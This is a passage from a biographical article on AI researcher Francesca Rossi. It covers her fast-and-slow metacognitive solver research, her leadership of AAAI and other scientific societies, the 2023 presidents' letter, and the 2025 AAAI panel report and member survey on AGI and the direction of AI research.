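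Rossi's recent work uses language models. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary language model as the fast solver. The slow solver is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. In an added feedback loop, the metacognitive module checks each answer, sends the fast model feedback on errors and lets it try again, up to 15 times in the longest runs. The module calls the reasoning model only if the fast one keeps failing or stops improving. Neither model needs retraining.

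They tried this on correcting faulty programs and on colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. Graph colouring is a standard constraint satisfaction problem, so Rossi was back in her original field. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Task | Reasoning model alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs of 25 points | 2% | 42% |
| Correcting Python programs | 37% | 70% |
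| Correcting C++ programs | 40% | 73% |

The comparison favours the combined system, because the reasoning model had one attempt and no feedback. The reasoning model solved so few graph-colouring problems that nearly all of the gain there must have come from checking and retrying. Both models also had only 8 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. A conventional constraint solver can colour a graph of 25 points almost at once. The experiment does show that a reliable checker can greatly improve a general-purpose model's results without changing the model.

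Passing the fast model's failed attempts to the reasoning model helped with faulty programs but hurt results in graph colouring. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a faulty program needs only a local repair, so a near miss is a good starting point, whereas a wrong colouring may have to be redone from scratch.

These results only partly answer the objection. They show that the architecture can control a general-purpose model on tasks where a computer can check the answer, for example by counting connected points that share a colour or running the corrected code on a set of tests. No comparable test exists for whether an answer is fair or respectful. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that the checking and feedback modules have to be built for each domain. The same holds for *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026), a later offshoot by other researchers that uses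 the design to steer robots. Its module accepts a fast solver's path if the path reaches the goal without a collision.

Rossi thinks the separate checker makes the design useful for values. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an interview for IBM's own magazine, Brodsky reports her view that a language model learns from noisy and biased internet data, so nobody should count on it to pick the right values for each situation. She proposes evaluators that compare each answer with a company's policies or ethical standards and ask for a better one if necessary. Different countries or business units could have their own evaluators, and only those would need updating when the rules changed. This is a sensible way to organize the work, and easier to audit than values a model learns in training. But an evaluator has to understand a text to judge whether it is fair, so in practice it will often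 be another language model with similar faults.

The best evidence that learned values can carry over to new situations comes from outside Rossi's group. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained language-model agents to apply a chosen moral framework, then tested them on unfamiliar situations. Their alignment scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, and by 0.450 for deontological reasoning, which judges them by duties. However, the same method can teach either framework, so whoever does the training must choose between them.

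Rossi and Mattei had raised that problem in 2018, when they asked who would decide the ethical principles for machines, since these differ between cultures and change over time. They wanted social scientists, consumer groups, policy makers and the people affected to help answer this question, and thought scientific associations such as AAAI should help lead the discussion.

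## Leading the scientific societies: JAIR, IJCAI and AAAI

Rossi had been helping to run scientific associations for fifteen years when she and Mattei gave them a part in that discussion. From 2003 to 2007 she was president of the Association for Constraint Programming, which holds the annual conference of her first field. The president leads a small volunteer committee that decides where the conference meets and who organizes it.

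From 2013 to 2015 she was president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), whose trustees run one of the oldest conferences covering the whole of AI. The conference had met every second year since 1969 and became annual in 2016. Much of the preparation for that change must have fallen in her term. She also served as editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), which has published its papers free online since 1993. The editor-in-chief sets the journal's policy and passes submissions to associate editors, who find reviewers.

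Most of her service has been to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). She sat on its council until 2016 and was general chair of its 2020 conference in New York. A general chair oversees the event, while the programme chairs select the papers. One of the speakers was Kahneman, whose work inspired SOFAI.

Rossi also helped to start the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which AAAI and ACM first held in 2018. She chose the first programme with an economist, a lawyer and a philosopher. She has been on the steering committee ever since and was general chair in Montreal in 2023. The conference was still meeting in 2025.

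### President of AAAI

AAAI's leaders serve two years as president-elect, two as president and two as past president. When AAAI (2022) announced that Rossi had become president that July, it explained that this arrangement is meant to provide continuity. The president is the society's principal executive officer. The past president helps the president and chairs the committees that nominate candidates for office, choose fellows and give several of the awards.

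Rossi was president of AAAI for more than two years. Many short biographies give her term as 2022–2024, but AAAI's list of past officers gives 2022–2025. The society probably shifted its whole calendar of terms. In July 2022 its members elected Maria Chang and Kristian Kersting to the council for three years, which should have ended in 2025, but in June 2025 AAAI listed both as serving through 2026. By then Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon University was president. AAAI's page of officers still listed him as president in late November 2026, with Michael Wooldridge of Oxford as president-elect and Rossi as past president. If the two-year rule holds from now on, she will leave that post in 2027.

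Under a decision from her presidency, authors who submit papers may use ChatGPT and similar tools but should declare it, and they may not list a tool as an author. In *Interview with Francesca Rossi* (Rafai, 2024), Rossi said this is because an author must be able to take responsibility for everything in the paper, which a program cannot do.

### The presidents' letter of April 2023

In April 2023, a few days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Rossi answered with a letter on the AAAI website, *Working together on our future with AI*. Her elected successor as AAAI president and all 17 living former presidents also signed it.

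The letter begins with benefits, such as cancer screening, weather forecasts and the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins. The presidents then list their concerns: errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors", and effects on jobs. Their proposals divide the work between three groups:

- Governments should pay for scientists to study large models, encourage good practice in risk assessment, regulate applications and act against criminal uses.
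- Companies should give university researchers access to their models and computing resources, and be open about their work on safety and fairness.
- AAAI and its members should do more on safety, ethics and social effects, and bring these subjects into their main conferences.

The pause letter warned of "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems, as the NZ Herald quoted it, and called for a temporary stop to the largest training runs. The presidents wanted governments to regulate applications, as Rossi and IBM do, and did not mention a race or a loss of control. They set no deadlines and named no one to check whether companies complied, so a company could have accepted the whole letter without delaying any product.

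The presidents' letter took no position on a pause, so people could sign both it and the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Bart Selman, Rossi's predecessor as president, signed both and is among the leading signatories of the Institute's letter. Nineteen people with different views could agree on the presidents' text, which probably explains why they all signed and why its proposals were mild.

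### The panel on the future of AI research

The larger document of her presidency is the report of a panel she started in the summer of 2024. In 2008 AAAI's then president, Eric Horvitz, had commissioned a panel on the long-term effects of AI on society, according to AAAI. Rossi's panel had a wider remit, the direction of AI research as a whole. She picked 24 researchers, including Horvitz, and they met online every month and once in person, in January 2025. Another 15 people each contributed to one chapter. She announced the report at the AAAI conference in early 2025, when she was already the "outgoing" president, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

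AAAI (2025) published the report in March under the title *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. It has 17 chapters, which fall roughly into four groups:

- abilities and how to test them: reasoning, factuality and trustworthiness, agents, evaluation, embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies), and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking
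- links with other fields: cognitive science, hardware, scientific discovery
- effects on the world: ethics and safety, social good, sustainability, geopolitics
- the state of the field: public perception against reality, the diversity of approaches, research outside the AI community, the role of universities

Rossi's choice of panelists influenced the report. Three of the 24, Christian Bessiere, Eugene Freuder and Alan Mackworth, came from her old field of constraints. The panel included people from Microsoft and Sony, and two Google researchers helped with chapters, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic took part. Critics of those companies were well represented, including Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter and who wrote the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer.

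Conitzer and Russell argue against the usual division between "ethics" researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, and "safety" researchers, who study future ones such as loss of human control. They point out that AI can already be unsafe, and that building something with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would also be unethical. They trace the division partly to the field's history. Funding collapsed several times because researchers had promised too much, so academics learned to avoid speculating about the future and left it to philosophers. Rossi had worked on both sides, as a founder of the ethics conference and an adviser to the Future of Life Institute.

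The chapter on reasoning is closest to her early research. Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati distinguish the plausible reasoning of language models from the reasoning of constraint solvers, which is guaranteed to be correct. They want researchers to combine the two, especially in autonomous systems where mistakes are dangerous.

### What AAAI's members answered

The panel also surveyed the AAAI community, and 475 people replied. About a fifth were students. Most (67%) gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a company. Replies came mainly from North America (53%), Asia (20%) and Europe (19%), with about 8%, or fewer than 40 people, from the rest of the world.

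Most of the news coverage was about the AGI questions, which The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and TechSpot both report. The table includes these questions along with some main results from other chapters.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Which comes first, an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or the direct pursuit of AGI? | 77% the balance, 23% AGI |
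| Should AGI research stop until full safety mechanisms exist? | 70% against |
| Should the public own AGI that private companies develop? | 82% in favour |
| How much of human-level reasoning will need symbolic techniques, such as logic and constraint solving? | 62% at least half |
| Does the perception of AI's abilities match reality? | 79% no |
| Does a lack of rigour in evaluation hold back research? | 75% yes |

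The 475 respondents chose which themes to answer questions on, so these percentages do not describe all of them, let alone all AI researchers. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who wrote AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, says only 36% chose his theme, so the 79% is about 135 of 171 people. He warns that they selected themselves, and people annoyed by hype are more likely to pick a chapter about it. The same caution probably applies to the 76%, since AGI was also one of the themes.

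Press coverage left out much of this. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the result to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, which confuses the panel with the survey. Fortune (2025) contrasted the 76% with forecasts by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei's that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and noted that such predictions help justify huge spending on computers. That is a fair reason to distrust the companies, but academics who have spent their careers on other methods also have a stake in whether language models will be enough.

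*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how a larger, different sample would answer. A team at University College London wrote to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies from the summer of 2024. Only a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States. The response rate was 7.6%, so this sample was also self-selected. Asked for their single biggest worry, 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 3% existential risk. In the AAAI survey, 75% chose misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge. The gap is mostly due to how the question was asked, because AAAI's members could tick several items on a list, while the London team asked for one worry in the respondent's own words.

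### The scaling question after 2025

In the spring of 2025 many people wrongly took the 76% as a sign that progress was ending. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described recent models as stagnating and mentioned that GPT-5 had failed to appear. Russell told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. They also often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

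It is harder to judge whether the answer was right, because that depends on what counts as AGI and what counts as a current approach. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence for human-level intelligence is already clear. According to the summary in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that no single test can settle the matter, but argue that evidence accumulates and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker grounds. If they are right, AGI arrived within about a year of the survey. Someone who thinks a general intelligence must also keep learning from experience, as a person does, can still disagree.

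The models of late 2026 are more than enlarged versions of those of 2024. Developers also trained them to reason at length, gave them tools and set them up to work in groups. A member who meant only that size would not be enough therefore has a good defence. A member who meant the whole line of research has a weaker one, because reasoning models already existed when the report came out, and its chapter on reasoning cites one. On that broader reading, the 76% were too pessimistic, at least about how far the approach would go.

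The members' preferred alternative, combining neural networks with symbolic methods, has done less well. The strongest systems are still neural networks. Their use of symbolic programs such as proof checkers supports the general idea, but these tools hardly seem to do half of the reasoning. Rossi shares the members' doubt about size. *Beyond big models*, Brodsky's article in IBM's magazine, quotes her as sceptical that larger models will suffice. Her own design, which has fast and slow solvers, is the kind of combination the members had in mind.

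Progress in AI cannot refute the answers about priorities, because they are not forecasts, but it makes them more urgent. The 70% of respondents who opposed stopping AGI research took a position consistent with Rossi's opposition in 2026 to slowing AI, but their answer is weak evidence about that year's proposals. The question was about a halt until full safety mechanisms exist, which could last indefinitely. Amodei's proposed wait of two or three months is much shorter, and some of the 70% might accept it.

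Brooks's respondents also suggested a useful way to settle such disputes, a public record of AI predictions that someone would check regularly. The chapter reports 59% support for the idea, but its breakdown (40% agreed and 29% strongly agreed) adds up to 69%. The survey's answer on scaling would belong in that record.

The report has led to further work. The Computing Community Consortium, a US computing body, presented its *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) as a complement to the report, after discussions that began with AAAI fellows at the 2025 conference. Rossi has moderated video discussions among the panel's members. The first, in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), was about AGI, and the series was still running in July 2026, with a discussion of scientific integrity.

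### Honours

Three scientific bodies honoured Rossi before she joined IBM, when she was known mainly for her work on constraints and preferences. In 2008 the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), then called ECCAI, made her a fellow, a title it gives for sustained contributions to AI in Europe. In 2010 the Association for Constraint Programming gave her its distinguished service award, three years after her term as its president ended. AAAI elected her a fellow in 2012. It chooses fellows mainly for advances in theory or applications, but also considers leadership in scientific societies. As past president of AAAI, Rossi now chairs the committee that selects them.
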